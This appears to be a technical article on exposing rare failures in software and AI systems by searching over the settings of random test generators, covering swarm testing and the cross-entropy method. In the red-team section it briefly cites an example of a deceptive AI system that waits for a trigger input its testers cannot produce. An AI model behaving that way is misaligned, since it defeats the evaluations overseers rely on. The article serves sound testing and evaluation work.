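# Searching over randomised families of input distributions to find model failures

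## Inputs, generators and the rate of failure

Searching over randomised families of input distributions is a way to test software, and more recently AI systems, for failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. The tester writes a program that generates random test inputs, then varies the program's settings until the failure becomes common.

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. When they asked customer support about it, "Sam" replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy. Fortune reported that "Sam" was an AI bot that had made the policy up. Suppose a similar bot answers ordinary questions correctly but invents a policy for one email in a million. Its maker tests it on a few thousand emails, sees nothing wrong and releases it. At ten million emails a month, the bot will mislead about ten customers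 a month. Parulekar and Liu (2026) make the general point in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties.

### The failure rate and the number of tests

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the definition that the rest of this subject needs. A system M takes an input x (here a customer's email) and returns an output M(x), the reply. A failure check C is the rule, program or judge model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, with C(M(x)) = 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. An input distribution D assigns a probability to each possible email. The failure rate is then

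p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

On this definition, a system's failure rate depends on the input distribution. A bot that fails on one in a million of all a company's emails may fail on one in five emails of some narrow kind.

Most deployed language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same email well once and badly the next time. Wu and Hilton remove this randomness by making the model always pick its most likely next token. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, keep it, and separate the randomness that a tester controls (the input) from the randomness that the tester neither controls nor sees. Each input then has its own probability of failure, and p is the average of those probabilities over D. One good reply to an email therefore doesn't rule out a bad reply to the same email.

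How many tests does it take to see a failure? If each test draws a fresh input from D, independently of the others, a single test passes with probability 1 − p and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability p of failure on each test is one in a million, ten thousand tests give a 1% chance of seeing the failure and a million tests give a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes almost 3 million tests, and for any small p it takes about 3/p. These figures assume independent tests. A tester who writes a thousand email templates and fills in each one three thousand times has not made 3 million independent draws, and may have made closer to a thousand.

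Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated humanoid trained to stand. Their median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, where an episode is one run from one starting pose. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, they would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than they had used for training. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Under plain random testing, 36 never fell, so the tests could not be used to rank those 36.

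Seeing one failure is also much easier than measuring p. When p is far below 1/n, the share of failures among n tests is almost always zero, and Wu and Hilton note that this result can't be used to distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. To obtain true rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5 for their experiments, they ran small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each distribution. That is feasible for a model of one to four layers that produces a single token, but not for an agent that works for an hour on each task.

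### Three ways to search

One response is to search for a single failing input. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls this falsification, and the search ends once it finds an input that makes the system violate its specification. This can be very quick. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of failure on earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid and used it to find a fall after a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. But this kind of search doesn't take into account how typical the failing input is. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the tester knew exactly how risky each input was, the fastest strategy would be to run the riskiest one repeatedly. That would show whether a failure exists but leave p unknown. A variant in the survey looks for the most likely failing input, which favours realistic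 failures but still returns a single case rather than a failure rate.

Sampling from one fixed distribution does give a failure rate, but it requires the sampling effort just worked out. Corso and colleagues treat this as a separate task, failure-probability estimation, and link it to acceptance and certification, where someone has to decide whether the probability is low enough.

Searching over a generator's settings lies between these. The tester still samples inputs at random but keeps changing the distribution to find one under which the failure is common. The result is a description of a kind of input and its failure rate. Swarm testing, which randomly switches features of a software-test generator on and off, works this way, and so do searches over categories of user requests to a language model.

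### Settings, members and families

A generator is a program or model that produces test inputs at random. Programmers have long used generators in property-based testing, where a tool checks a stated rule, such as that a sorted list must be in order, on hundreds or thousands of random inputs. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how much the settings matter. A generator builds a list by choosing, at each step, whether to stop or add another element. With even odds, half of all lists are empty and half of the rest have length one. Ignoring any cap on length, about one list in a thousand reaches ten elements. If the programmer raises the probability of adding an element to two in three, about one in 58 does. Each test is then about eighteen times more likely to trigger a bug that needs ten elements, even though the sorting program is unchanged.

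Tjoa and colleagues wrote software that picks such weights automatically. Generators tuned to produce varied and valid inputs found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster on standard benchmarks. The software tuned them before any test ran and used no information about failures, so the gain came only from a better spread of inputs.

For the support bot, the generator could be a language model that writes customer emails. Suppose it takes four parameters: language (four options), length (three), tone (three) and topic (ten).

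| Term | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting, θ | one choice of values for the generator's parameters | Polish, long, angry, about being logged out |
| Member, D_θ | the input distribution that the generator produces at that setting | the many different emails it might write to that order |
| Family | all the members that the allowed settings produce | 4 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 360 distributions |
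| Setting distribution | the probability distribution from which the tester draws settings | each of the 360 equally likely |
| Member failure rate, p(θ) | the probability that an input drawn from D_θ causes a failure | the share of those emails for which the bot invents a policy |

The choice of a setting is random, and so is the email the generator writes at that setting. A parameter can also be a weight rather than a fixed value, as in the list generator, so a setting might be 70% of emails in Polish and 30% in English.

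Suppose the bot makes up a policy in reply to 20% of long, angry Polish emails about being logged out, and never does so for other emails. At that setting p(θ) is 0.2, and a tester needs 14 emails for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the tester instead draws a new setting for every email, with all 360 equally likely, the overall rate is the average of p(θ) over the settings, which is 0.2/360, or one in 1,800. The tester then needs about 5,400 emails for the same 95% chance. If only one real email in 200,000 is of this kind, the failure rate in real use is one in a million, and a tester sampling real emails again needs about 3 million.

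All three calculations concern the same bot and the same failure. Most of the saving comes from a setting distribution that produces the rare kind of email one time in 360, whereas customers send it one time in 200,000. The calculations also separate three questions that testing reports often conflate: whether a failure exists, how often it occurs under a given distribution, and how often it would occur under the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs that the system receives in real use. Testing the bot cannot supply the figure of one in 200,000, because that figure depends on what customers send.

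One example is the test program in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The program draws, in turn, a type of scenario (such as a cancellation, a large group or a complicated diet), English or Mandarin, an anonymous or a recognised customer, and a length of five to nine customer turns. With 34 types of scenario, this allows 680 combinations, each of which can produce many different conversations.

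### A red team is also a distribution

Companies often look for rare failures by hiring a red team, people who try to make the system misbehave. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, the AI safety organisation where Wu and Hilton also worked, proposes treating a red team as a process that produces inputs. The team's habits, tools, favourite tricks and luck are all part of that process. One can call the process D and ask how likely it is to produce an input on which the system fails. This probability is defined even if the team never finds such an input, because the process may still have had a small chance of producing one.

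If each of a red team's attempts has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure, 10,000 attempts will find nothing about 99% of the time. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that the failure rate is zero rather than one in a million.

The formula is hard to apply to people because a good red team learns from each attempt, so its attempts are not independent. One can treat the whole campaign as a single draw, but then n is 1, and the team can't repeat the campaign without remembering what it learned. A generator avoids this problem because the tester can keep its setting fixed and sample it as often as the budget allows.

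Both are limited by their support, the set of inputs that a distribution can produce. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive system that waits for a particular input the testers do not know of or cannot construct. That input has probability zero under the testers' process, so more sampling will not find it. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible real input some probability, however small. Plain sampling would almost never reach most of those inputs, so they want ways of estimating p that do not depend on finding a failure first.

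### When the failure check is wrong

So far C has been a perfect judge. Real checks miss some failures and raise false alarms, and both errors carry through to every number computed from them. Let r be the share of true failures that the check catches and f the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who use language models to measure how often Pinterest users see forbidden content, write the measured rate as

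m = r·p + f·(1 − p).

When p is small, the second term dominates. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of all flags false. For the support bot, with f at 1%, a run of 3 million emails yields about 30,000 false alarms and three real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) covers the 21 automated evaluators that the education company MagicSchool runs on its product. It reports that, in practice, even a 1% false-positive rate is enough to overwhelm the analysts who review the flags.

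Missed failures are harder to notice. In the detection formula, r·p replaces p, so a check that catches one failure in five needs five times as many tests, or 15 million for the bot. This assumes the check has some chance of catching any given failure, but often it has no chance of catching any in a whole class. In one batch of the coffee agent's conversations, human reviewers confirmed nine recurring problems, of which the automatic check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged none. Zhang and colleagues read the judge model's notes on a later set of 220 conversations and found a possible bug mentioned in 125 of them. But the pass-or-fail verdict depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores.

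A tester who knows r and f can partly correct for this. Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, p = (m − f)/(r − f). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) starts from the same quantities and combines a small set of outputs that humans have labelled with a much larger set that only the judge has assessed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead, comparing the measured rate with f + (r − f)·α, where α is the highest true failure rate the tester will tolerate. If r is 90% and f is 2%, a limit of 1% becomes 2.88%.

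These corrections work only when failures are common. To recover a rate of one in a million, the tester must know f to within about one in a million, which would take millions of human-checked replies. Zhang and colleagues observe that no correction can recover the true rate when a check never flags anything, as with the coffee agent.

A search over settings eases the first of these problems. If p(θ) is 20%, r is 90% and f is 1%, only about 4% of the flags are false, and a person can read fifty flagged replies in an afternoon. But f may vary between settings, which creates a new problem. For example, the judge may read Polish badly and flag harmless replies to Polish emails. The search will then settle on Polish and report the judge's errors as failures of the bot. Someone has to read a sample of replies from any setting the search picks out, including some that the check passed, before the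 estimate of p(θ) can be trusted.

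## Why changing the generator's settings exposes rare failures

The support bot's tester could vary four things about an email. Test generators for ordinary software have long had similar parameters, usually switches that allow or forbid some element, such as a particular command. Testers used to look for one good setting of these switches. They allowed as many elements as possible, because a test without some element cannot reveal a bug that needs it, and ran as many tests as they could. In *Swarm Testing*, Groce, Zhang and colleagues (2012) proposed leaving elements out at random instead, with different ones missing from different tests.

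### How swarm testing works

The tester lists the features of a test, which are the properties the generator can directly control. For a file system, these might be nine operations, including read, write, open and close. The tester then tosses a fair coin for each feature to decide whether to allow it, and the generator builds random tests from the allowed features only. Each round of coin tosses gives one setting, so nine features give 2^9 = 512 possible settings. After some tests, the tester tosses the coins again to get a new setting. With 48 hours of computer time, a tester could draw 64 settings and run each for 45 minutes, or draw a new setting for every test.

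Groce and colleagues illustrate the effect with a stack, a data structure in which "push" puts an item on top and "pop" takes the top item off. Suppose the program crashes whenever the stack has to hold more than 32 items. An ordinary generator chooses push or pop with equal probability at each step. The pops keep undoing the pushes, so the stack stays short and only about one test in 370,000 causes the crash. Under swarm testing, a third of tests contain both operations, a third only pops and a third only pushes. Every push-only test of more than 32 steps crashes the program. About one test in 16 causes the crash, which is about 23,000 times the rate with the ordinary generator.

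Another example is a file system that crashes when a test opens files 64 times without closing any, because the table of open files overflows. With all nine operations allowed, far fewer than one in 100,000 tests of 512 steps causes the crash. But a quarter of all settings allow "open" and forbid "close", so a set of 64 settings includes about 16 of these. If such a setting also forbids one more operation, seven remain, and a test opens files about 73 times on average. Groce and colleagues put the chance of a crash at over 80% for tests like these. In 48 hours, or about 100,000 tests, the 64 settings would almost certainly find the bug, which the ordinary generator would almost certainly miss.

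In the blog post *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out*, Regehr, one of Groce's co-authors, points out that the ordinary generator could also produce every test that swarm testing produces. Swarm testing only changes how often each test comes up. The overall mix of operations stays about the same. In the stack example, half of all operations are still pushes, but they are bunched together in some tests and missing from others.

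### Suppressors and crowding-out

In these examples, push and open are triggers, features the failure cannot occur without. Pop and close are suppressors, features that make the failure less likely.

Some suppressors directly prevent the failure, as a pop does when it undoes a push. In a file system, the "sync" operation empties the buffers and so prevents failures that need a full buffer. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, may skip a faulty optimisation when the source code contains pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), so the bug is never triggered.

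Other features do harm only by taking up room in the test. An operation that reads the top item of a stack doesn't change the stack, but each use leaves one fewer step for a push. Groce and colleagues call this passive suppression, or crowding out. It affects any generator that produces tests of limited length.

*Help, Help, I'm Being Suppressed!*, a follow-up study by Groce, Zhang and colleagues, measured how common suppressors are. They ran coin-toss tests on compilers, a file system, JavaScript engines and several smaller programs. For each crash or other behaviour, they computed F, the share of the tests showing that behaviour that contained a given feature. The coin allows each feature half the time, so an irrelevant feature should appear in about half of those tests. They counted a feature as a trigger if the 95% confidence interval for F was entirely above one half, and as a suppressor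 if it was entirely below. Because a coin decides which features a test may contain, a hidden common cause cannot explain the difference. The behaviour is F/(1 − F) times as likely with the feature as without it.

The strongest suppressor they found in the compilers had an F of 0.08, so the failure was more than eleven times as likely without the feature. The failure was a bug that made Clang 2.7 run out of memory, and the feature let the generated program accept command-line arguments. Without arguments, one variable had a fixed value, so the compiler optimised the program more aggressively and fell into an endless loop. A tester who did not know about the bug would have had no reason to switch that feature off.

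Counting each feature once per program and type of behaviour, 987 of 1,232 features suppressed at least one behaviour and 994 triggered at least one, and often the same feature did both. In the 2012 compiler experiment, pointers made 33% of the crash bugs more likely and 41% of them less likely. A single setting therefore cannot suit all bugs.

Most suppressors have a much weaker effect than pops have on stack overflows. For the average compiler crash, the strongest suppressor had an F of 0.36, so the crash was less than twice as likely without it. This average may understate the effect, because Groce and colleagues could only study behaviours that occurred at least four times, and strongly suppressed ones may never have occurred.

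The same data help to explain why choosing features by coin toss works. The average compiler crash had about three triggers and two suppressors among 28 features. Even if a crash required all three triggers to be included and both suppressors to be left out, one setting in 32 would meet that condition, regardless of the other 23 features.

Common failures can also hide rare ones. In one JavaScript engine, the most frequent suppressor was a kind of assignment that made 11 failures less likely. The assignment made the engine fail in one of three common ways before the rarer failures could occur, and Groce and colleagues found no other link to those failures in the code. Leaving the assignment out let the tests run longer.

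### What the experiments found

The largest experiment in the 2012 paper used Csmith, a generator of random C programs that had already led to more than 400 bug reports. Groce and colleagues ran its programs through 17 versions of five C compilers for a week with every language feature allowed, and for another week with swarm testing. The swarm run used 1,000 settings, and each setting allowed each of 19 language features with probability one half. Groce and colleagues counted distinct crash messages because the same bug may crash a compiler on many programs.

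| | All features allowed | Swarm testing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 47,477 | 66,699 |
| Programs that crashed at least one compiler | 22,691 | 15,851 |
| Distinct crashes | 73 | 104 |
| Distinct crashes that the other run missed | 16 | 47 |
| Distinct crashes, counting only the buggiest version of each compiler | 37 | 56 |

Swarm testing found 42% more distinct crashes than a generator with every feature allowed, even though the share of programs that caused a crash fell from 48% to 24%. With every feature allowed, the generator kept triggering the same bugs, so a tester who ranked the two methods by overall failure rate would have chosen the worse one.

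Programs with fewer features are quicker to generate and compile, so the swarm run tested more of them. This explains only part of the gain, because swarm testing still did better when Groce and colleagues compared equal numbers of programs, which gave the ordinary generator 40% more computer time. The result was also consistent from day to day. Regehr reports 33 to 44 distinct crashes in each of seven 24-hour swarm runs, against 29 to 36 in the ordinary ones. In the last row of the table, a bug present in several versions of a compiler is counted only once, which widens the gap.

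The evidence from the file system, YAFFS2, is more mixed. The researchers made 532 copies of the program, planted one small error in each, and counted how many errors the tests revealed. They expected well over half of the errors to be in code that their tests could not run. Each method had 72 hours, and each test had 200 steps drawn from 23 operations. With 100 settings, swarm testing revealed 97 errors and ordinary testing revealed 94. In a longer comparison with 500 settings, they revealed 97 and 95. The two methods differed far more in the number of distinct paths they took through the code, 64,845 against 35,432.

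Ordinary testing reached slightly more blocks of code in the longer comparison. Most of the blocks that only ordinary testing reached belonged to "rename", which the coin flips excluded from about half of the settings. YAFFS2's main author considers "rename" the most complex operation tested. Groce and colleagues suggest allowing such a feature in more than half of the settings.

They also tested a small data structure, a red-black tree, with seven operations and only ten steps per test. In tests this short, each operation already has a 20% chance of being absent, so swarm testing adds little. One set of 10 random settings revealed 190 planted errors, against 187 for ordinary testing, but a set of 20 revealed only 175. With so few settings, the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn.

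### Bugs that need many features at once

One objection is that some bugs need many features together. Groce and colleagues consider a file-system bug that needs seven operations. Only one setting in 128 allows all seven, so there is about a 60% chance that none of the settings in a set of 64 can reveal the bug.

They reply that larger sets rarely have this problem. With 1,000 settings, there is a more than 95% chance that at least one of them allows any given eight features together. They also argue that a setting that allows the required features will usually forbid many others, so the required ones appear more often and interact more.

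A simple model shows how much this second argument matters. Suppose the generator chooses each step evenly from 20 operations, and the bug needs one exact sequence of consecutive steps. If the sequence consists of three different operations, swarm testing makes it about 17% less likely to start at any given point in a test. All three operations are allowed only one time in eight, but they then compete with fewer other operations, which makes up most of the loss. If the sequence has six steps and still uses only three operations, swarm testing makes it almost nine times as likely. Each different operation the bug needs roughly halves the chance of triggering it, and each step in the sequence roughly doubles that chance.

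The objection does hold for some bugs in the model. If a bug needs seven different operations in an exact sequence and there are only nine to choose from, a setting that can trigger the bug can leave out at most two, and swarm testing makes the sequence about 45 times less likely.

Groce and colleagues suggest that the set of settings include one that allows everything. If one test in ten uses that setting, no bug can be more than ten times harder to hit than if every test used it. They left that setting out of their own experiments to make the comparison clearer.

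### A randomised family is one mixture

Let q(θ) be the probability that the tester draws setting θ. If the tester draws a new setting for every test and ignores earlier results, the probability of getting a particular input x is

D̄(x) = Σ q(θ)·D_θ(x), summed over all settings θ.

This is a single fixed distribution, called a mixture. Its failure rate is the average of the member failure rates,

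p̄ = Σ q(θ)·p(θ).

The support bot's rate of one in 1,800 was an average of this kind. A single generator that tossed the coins internally at the start of each test would produce the same distribution of tests. Randomising the settings therefore makes a failure easier to find only if the mixture gives more probability to the inputs that cause that failure than the old distribution did.

Probabilities sum to one, so the mixture must give less probability to other inputs. In the stack example, tests that contain both operations fall to a third of the total. For the compilers, the crashes that the ordinary generator produced most often became less common. This is usually a good trade, because a tester gains little from hitting the same bug again. In the longer file-system comparison, ordinary testing revealed each planted error an average of 3,756 times, counting only the errors it could find.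 The ordinary generator is very unlikely to trigger the bugs still missing after so much testing, so a distribution with a different shape has a better chance of reaching them.

The mixture also depends on the odds of including each feature. Groce and colleagues found that triggers were both stronger and more common than suppressors, which suggests that even odds are not ideal. But they warn against simply fitting the odds to the bugs already found, because the generator would then specialise in finding those bugs.

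### One test per setting, or several

Suppose the tester can afford n tests and divides them into K settings with m tests at each, so that n = K·m. The tester draws each setting independently from q. Write E for the average over settings. The chance that all m tests at a randomly drawn setting pass is E[(1 − p(θ))^m], so the chance of missing the failure altogether is

(E[(1 − p(θ))^m])^K.

With one test per setting, the chance of missing it is (1 − p̄)^n.

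Jensen's inequality allows a comparison of the two. For any convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards, the average of g(t) is at least as large as g of the average of t. The function t^m is convex for t between 0 and 1. Putting t = 1 − p(θ) gives

E[(1 − p(θ))^m] ≥ (1 − p̄)^m.

Raising both sides to the power K turns the right-hand side into (1 − p̄)^n. So for a fixed number of tests, running several tests per setting is at least as likely to miss the failure as running one test per setting. When m is greater than 1, the two probabilities are equal only if every setting has the same failure rate.

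The difference can be large. Suppose one setting in 1,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail. The tester runs 10,000 tests.

| Settings drawn | Tests at each | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 9.5% |

The expected number of failures is five in every row. With 10,000 settings, the failures come one at a time, so the tester nearly always sees some. With 100 settings, the tester usually draws no bad setting and sees no failures, but occasionally draws one and sees about fifty failures.

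Repeating tests at the same setting is much less wasteful when the model rarely fails even at the bad setting. If it failed there once in 10,000 tests instead of half the time, a hundred tests at that setting would be almost a hundred times as likely to reveal the failure as one test. Drawing 100 settings and testing each 100 times would then be nearly as good as drawing 10,000 settings and testing each once.

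Groce and colleagues used fixed sets of settings in most of their experiments, with about 67 programs per setting in the compiler run. They thought using a new setting for every test might be the best practice where possible, and tried it on a version of the file-system tester with 37 operations. In 5,000 tests, swarm testing found 123 planted errors, compared with 113 for ordinary testing, and took less time.

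Testers still have reasons to repeat a setting. One failure shows that p(θ) is above zero but not whether it is 50% or 1%. A hundred new tests at the same setting give the rate to within about ten percentage points. Repetition also helps to describe the failure. Swarm testing hit one Clang bug 395 times, which was enough to show that every crashing program contained packed structs (records stored without gaps) and that bitfields (record fields a few bits wide) suppressed the crash. The compiler's source code then showed that bitfields had this effect because Clang did not call the faulty function for records that contained them.

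Set-up time can also affect how many tests to run at each setting. Suppose preparing a new setting takes as long as ten tests, and the tester in the example above has as much time as 10,000 tests would take. With one test per setting, the tester can try 909 settings and has a 37% chance of seeing the failure. With three tests per setting, the tester can try 769 settings and the chance rises to 49%. With ten, the chance falls to 39%. When set-up is quick, a tester does best to try each setting once until something fails, and then run many tests at the setting that failed.

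### Swarm testing in current software

Property-testing libraries took up the idea early. *Another new hypothesis feature* (MacIver, 2013) describes adding random on-off flags to Hypothesis, a Python library that has since become the most widely used of its kind. In 2019 Hypothesis adopted swarm testing by name for tests that consist of a sequence of operations, enabling a random subset of them. Its developers later found that Hypothesis could choose the empty subset, which made the test fail even when the program under test was correct. In 2026 the testing company Antithesis, which MacIver had joined, released Hegel, a family of libraries that starts with Rust and will extend to Go, C++ and other languages. Hegel runs Hypothesis in the background and takes all its random data from it.

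The tests for TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, randomise how likely each operation is as well as which operations are allowed. TigerBeetle's *Swarm Testing Data Structures* (2025) gives the example of a queue. If a test adds and removes items with equal probability, the queue stays short and the test never exercises a long one. TigerBeetle's code therefore picks how many kinds of operation to allow, then which ones, and then gives each a random weight between 1 and 100. If adding has a weight of 90 and removing has a weight of 10, a test of 1,000 steps ends with about 800 items in the queue.

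TigerBeetle's code always allows at least one operation. With 20 operations to choose from, it allows only one or two in one setting out of ten, whereas fair coin tosses do so in about one in 5,000. This makes it much better at finding bugs that require repeating one operation many times, such as the stack overflow.

Developers also test whole databases this way. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes a simulator, the VOPR, that runs several copies of the database in one process with a simulated clock, network and disks. It generates random combinations of network splits, disk corruption and crashes while clients send requests. Scenarios that would take months to occur in production take minutes in the simulator, and developers can replay any failure exactly. The simulator checks inside every copy because, in a cluster of three, two copies can keep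 answering requests while the third is stuck, and checking only the answers would miss this.

In *tigerbeetle lessons*, a set of notes for another testing project, the developer sb2bg reports that the VOPR has separate "swarm", "lite" and "performance" generators for its options. sb2bg also recommends that a failure report list the seed (the number that fixes the simulator's random choices) and every probability the simulator used. A tester needs this information to tell which setting produced the failure.

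Some projects randomise the system under test along with its inputs. The simulator for the database Limbo starts each run by drawing the shares of reads, writes and deletes, and the page size, which is a parameter of the database itself. The fuzzing code for Wasmtime, which runs programs in the portable WebAssembly format, draws a random configuration for both Wasmtime and the test program. Its developers describe this in the code comments as a form of "swarm testing", though Groce and colleagues kept the system fixed and varied only the tests. When the system varies too, p(θ) is the failure rate of one configuration of the system, which may not be one that anyone uses.

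wasm-smith's *Struct wasm_smith::SwarmConfig*, the swarm-testing configuration for a generator of random WebAssembly modules, draws upper limits on the contents of a module at random but no lower limits. Its developers explain that lower limits are more complicated to handle and do not widen the range of modules the generator can produce. That is true of the support, but a lower limit can still change the odds a great deal. If a bug appears only in modules with at least a hundred functions, requiring a hundred functions in every module makes it much easier to hit.

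## Steering the search towards settings that fail

Swarm testing chooses settings by tossing fair coins, regardless of earlier test results. A tester can instead use those results to choose the next settings. The tester draws some settings, runs several tests at each, scores how badly the system behaved, shifts the distribution over settings towards the highest-scoring ones, and repeats.

### Directed swarm testing

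The simplest version shifts the setting distribution only once. In *Generating Focused Random Tests Using Directed Swarm Testing*, Alipour, Groce and colleagues use this to concentrate random tests on one part of a program, such as a few lines a developer has just changed. They first run ordinary swarm tests and record which features each test allowed and which lines of code it reached. They then work out the triggers and suppressors for the target lines. Every new setting allows all the triggers and none of the suppressors, and a coin toss decides each remaining feature. If the target were the code that handles a full stack, every setting would allow push and forbid pop.

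Alipour and colleagues call this strategy "half-swarm". They also tried two strategies with a single fixed setting, one allowing everything except the suppressors and the other allowing only the triggers. They tested the YAFFS2 file system, the GCC compiler and SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine. They targeted lines that 10% to 30% of swarm tests had reached. The table shows how many times as often, on average, the directed tests reached a target line.

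| | Half-swarm | Everything except suppressors | Triggers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAFFS2 | 3.56 | 3.03 | 3.94 |
| GCC | 2.40 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| SpiderMonkey | 1.75 | 1.15 | 4.56 |

The 4.56 comes from only 19 sets of tests, compared with 260 for each of the other SpiderMonkey figures, because most triggers-only settings could not produce any tests. They left out some features that the generator needed but the statistical analysis had classed as irrelevant.

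The table uses undirected swarm testing as its baseline. Because swarm tests spread over more of the program, they often reach a given line less frequently than the ordinary generator's tests do. The gain over the ordinary generator was smaller. The average share of tests that reached the target rose from 67% to 82% for YAFFS2, from 34% to 43% for GCC and from 20% to 28% for SpiderMonkey.

A test can also reach a faulty line without failing, so Alipour and colleagues took seven known SpiderMonkey bugs and aimed tests at the code change that had introduced each one. Two of the bugs never appeared. On average, half-swarm tests found the other five 2.6 times as often as undirected tests, but only one of the five differences was statistically significant.

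This method needs a target that the first tests hit fairly often, since otherwise there are no statistics to work from. It also measures triggers and suppressors with about half the features switched on, and a feature's effect may change once the settings are very different. Repeating the update in smaller steps lets the tester measure the effects again after each step.

### The cross-entropy method

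The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s, repeats the update many times. Write q_v for the setting distribution, where v stands for the numbers that define it. For the support bot, v contains the probability of each language, length, tone and topic. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw N settings θ_1, …, θ_N from q_v.
2. Run m tests at each setting and average their scores to get S(θ_i).
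3. Keep the settings with the highest scores, a fixed share ρ of the total.
4. Find the values v̂ that make the kept settings most likely: v̂ = argmax_v Σ log q_v(θ_i), summed over the kept settings.
5. Replace v with α·v̂ + (1 − α)·v and go back to step 1.

If the tester draws each parameter independently from a short list of options, step 4 sets each option's probability to its share of the kept settings. For example, if six of the eight kept settings are in Polish, v̂ gives Polish a probability of 6/8. The method gets its name from this step, which minimises the cross-entropy (a measure of mismatch) between the kept settings and the new distribution.

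The support bot invents a policy in reply to 20% of long, angry Polish emails about being logged out, and never otherwise. Suppose a judge model also rates every reply from 0 to 100 for how far it strays from the company's written policies. Suppose too that replies stray a little further whenever an email is in Polish, long, angry or about being logged out. The tester draws 40 settings with all 360 equally likely, runs five emails at each, and keeps the eight settings with the highest average rating. With α = 0.8, one round might go like this:

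| Option | Probability before | Among the eight kept settings | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 25% | 6 | 65% |
| Long | 33% | 4 | 47% |
| Angry | 33% | 4 | 47% |
| About being logged out | 10% | 2 | 22% |

The probability of the combination of all four has risen from one in 360 to about one in 32. After 200 emails, the tester may not have seen any invented policies, but the next 40 settings have a 72% chance of including the combination that causes them, compared with 11% in the first round.

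The α in step 5 keeps the search from dropping options too soon. There are ten topics and only eight kept settings, so at least two topics don't appear in any kept setting. With α = 1, the probability of those topics would fall to zero and the search could never sample them again. With α = 0.8, each keeps a probability of 2%.

### Dangerous traffic on a simulated highway

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to self-driving cars in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated a 2 km stretch of I-80 in California with six vehicles, including the car under test. A setting fixes each vehicle's starting position, direction and speed, along with 404 numbers that govern how the other drivers behave. The score depends on the shortest time to collision during the run, with shorter times counted as more dangerous.

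For a car that relied mainly on lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, the search ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations with α = 0.8. The most selective version kept the most dangerous 1% in each round. The final setting distribution produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous situations as ordinary traffic. A second car drove from camera images, which made simulation about 15 times slower, so the search ran only 20 rounds of 1,000. Dangerous situations still became up to 18 times as common. These figures don't count the simulations used in the search itself, 500,000 for the first car and 20,000 for the second.

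The gains are much smaller than in the stack example, where swarm testing made the crash 23,000 times as common. But O'Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept the search close to ordinary traffic. They allowed only small changes to the numbers that control the other drivers, partly so that those drivers would still behave like people. They also changed step 4 by multiplying each kept setting's term by q_0(θ_i)/q_v(θ_i), where q_0 is the distribution of settings in ordinary traffic. This gives more weight to dangerous settings that are also common on real roads. They use a similar weighting to convert the search results into an accident rate for ordinary traffic.

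In the settings that the search favoured, other vehicles boxed the car in and the ones behind it drove 20% faster. Many of the resulting dangerous situations were sideswipes, partly because of the scoring. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which is nearer to its sides than to its front or back, so a sideswipe counted as more dangerous than a head-on or rear-end collision. Measuring from the edge of the car could have led the search to different accidents.

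### When every setting scores zero

Step 3 of the cross-entropy method works only if the scores differ. Suppose the tester scores each setting by its share of failures in 20 tests. A setting that fails once in 10,000 tests will pass all 20 tests 99.8% of the time, and one that fails ten times as often will pass them all 98% of the time. Both nearly always score zero, so the tester can't tell which is worse.

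On average, m tests at a setting produce m·p(θ) failures. When p(θ) is far below 1/m, almost every setting scores zero, so the tester keeps a random selection. With pass-or-fail scores, the first round on the support bot would have had a 93% chance of showing no failures. Uesato and colleagues gave this problem as their reason for not using the cross-entropy method on their humanoid. They estimated that the method would have needed significantly more than 300,000 episodes.

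The usual fix is a graded score, which also measures how close a passing test came to failing. For collisions, Corso and colleagues report that testers commonly use the miss distance, the distance between two vehicles at their closest approach. For more complicated rules, they describe a measure called robustness. For example, a rule might require that two aircraft never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At each moment, the tester subtracts 500 from the horizontal separation and 100 from the vertical separation, and keeps the larger result. The robustness is the smallest of these values over the whole flight. If the aircraft are 520 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, the results are 20 and −40, so the robustness is 20. A negative robustness means that the aircraft broke the rule.

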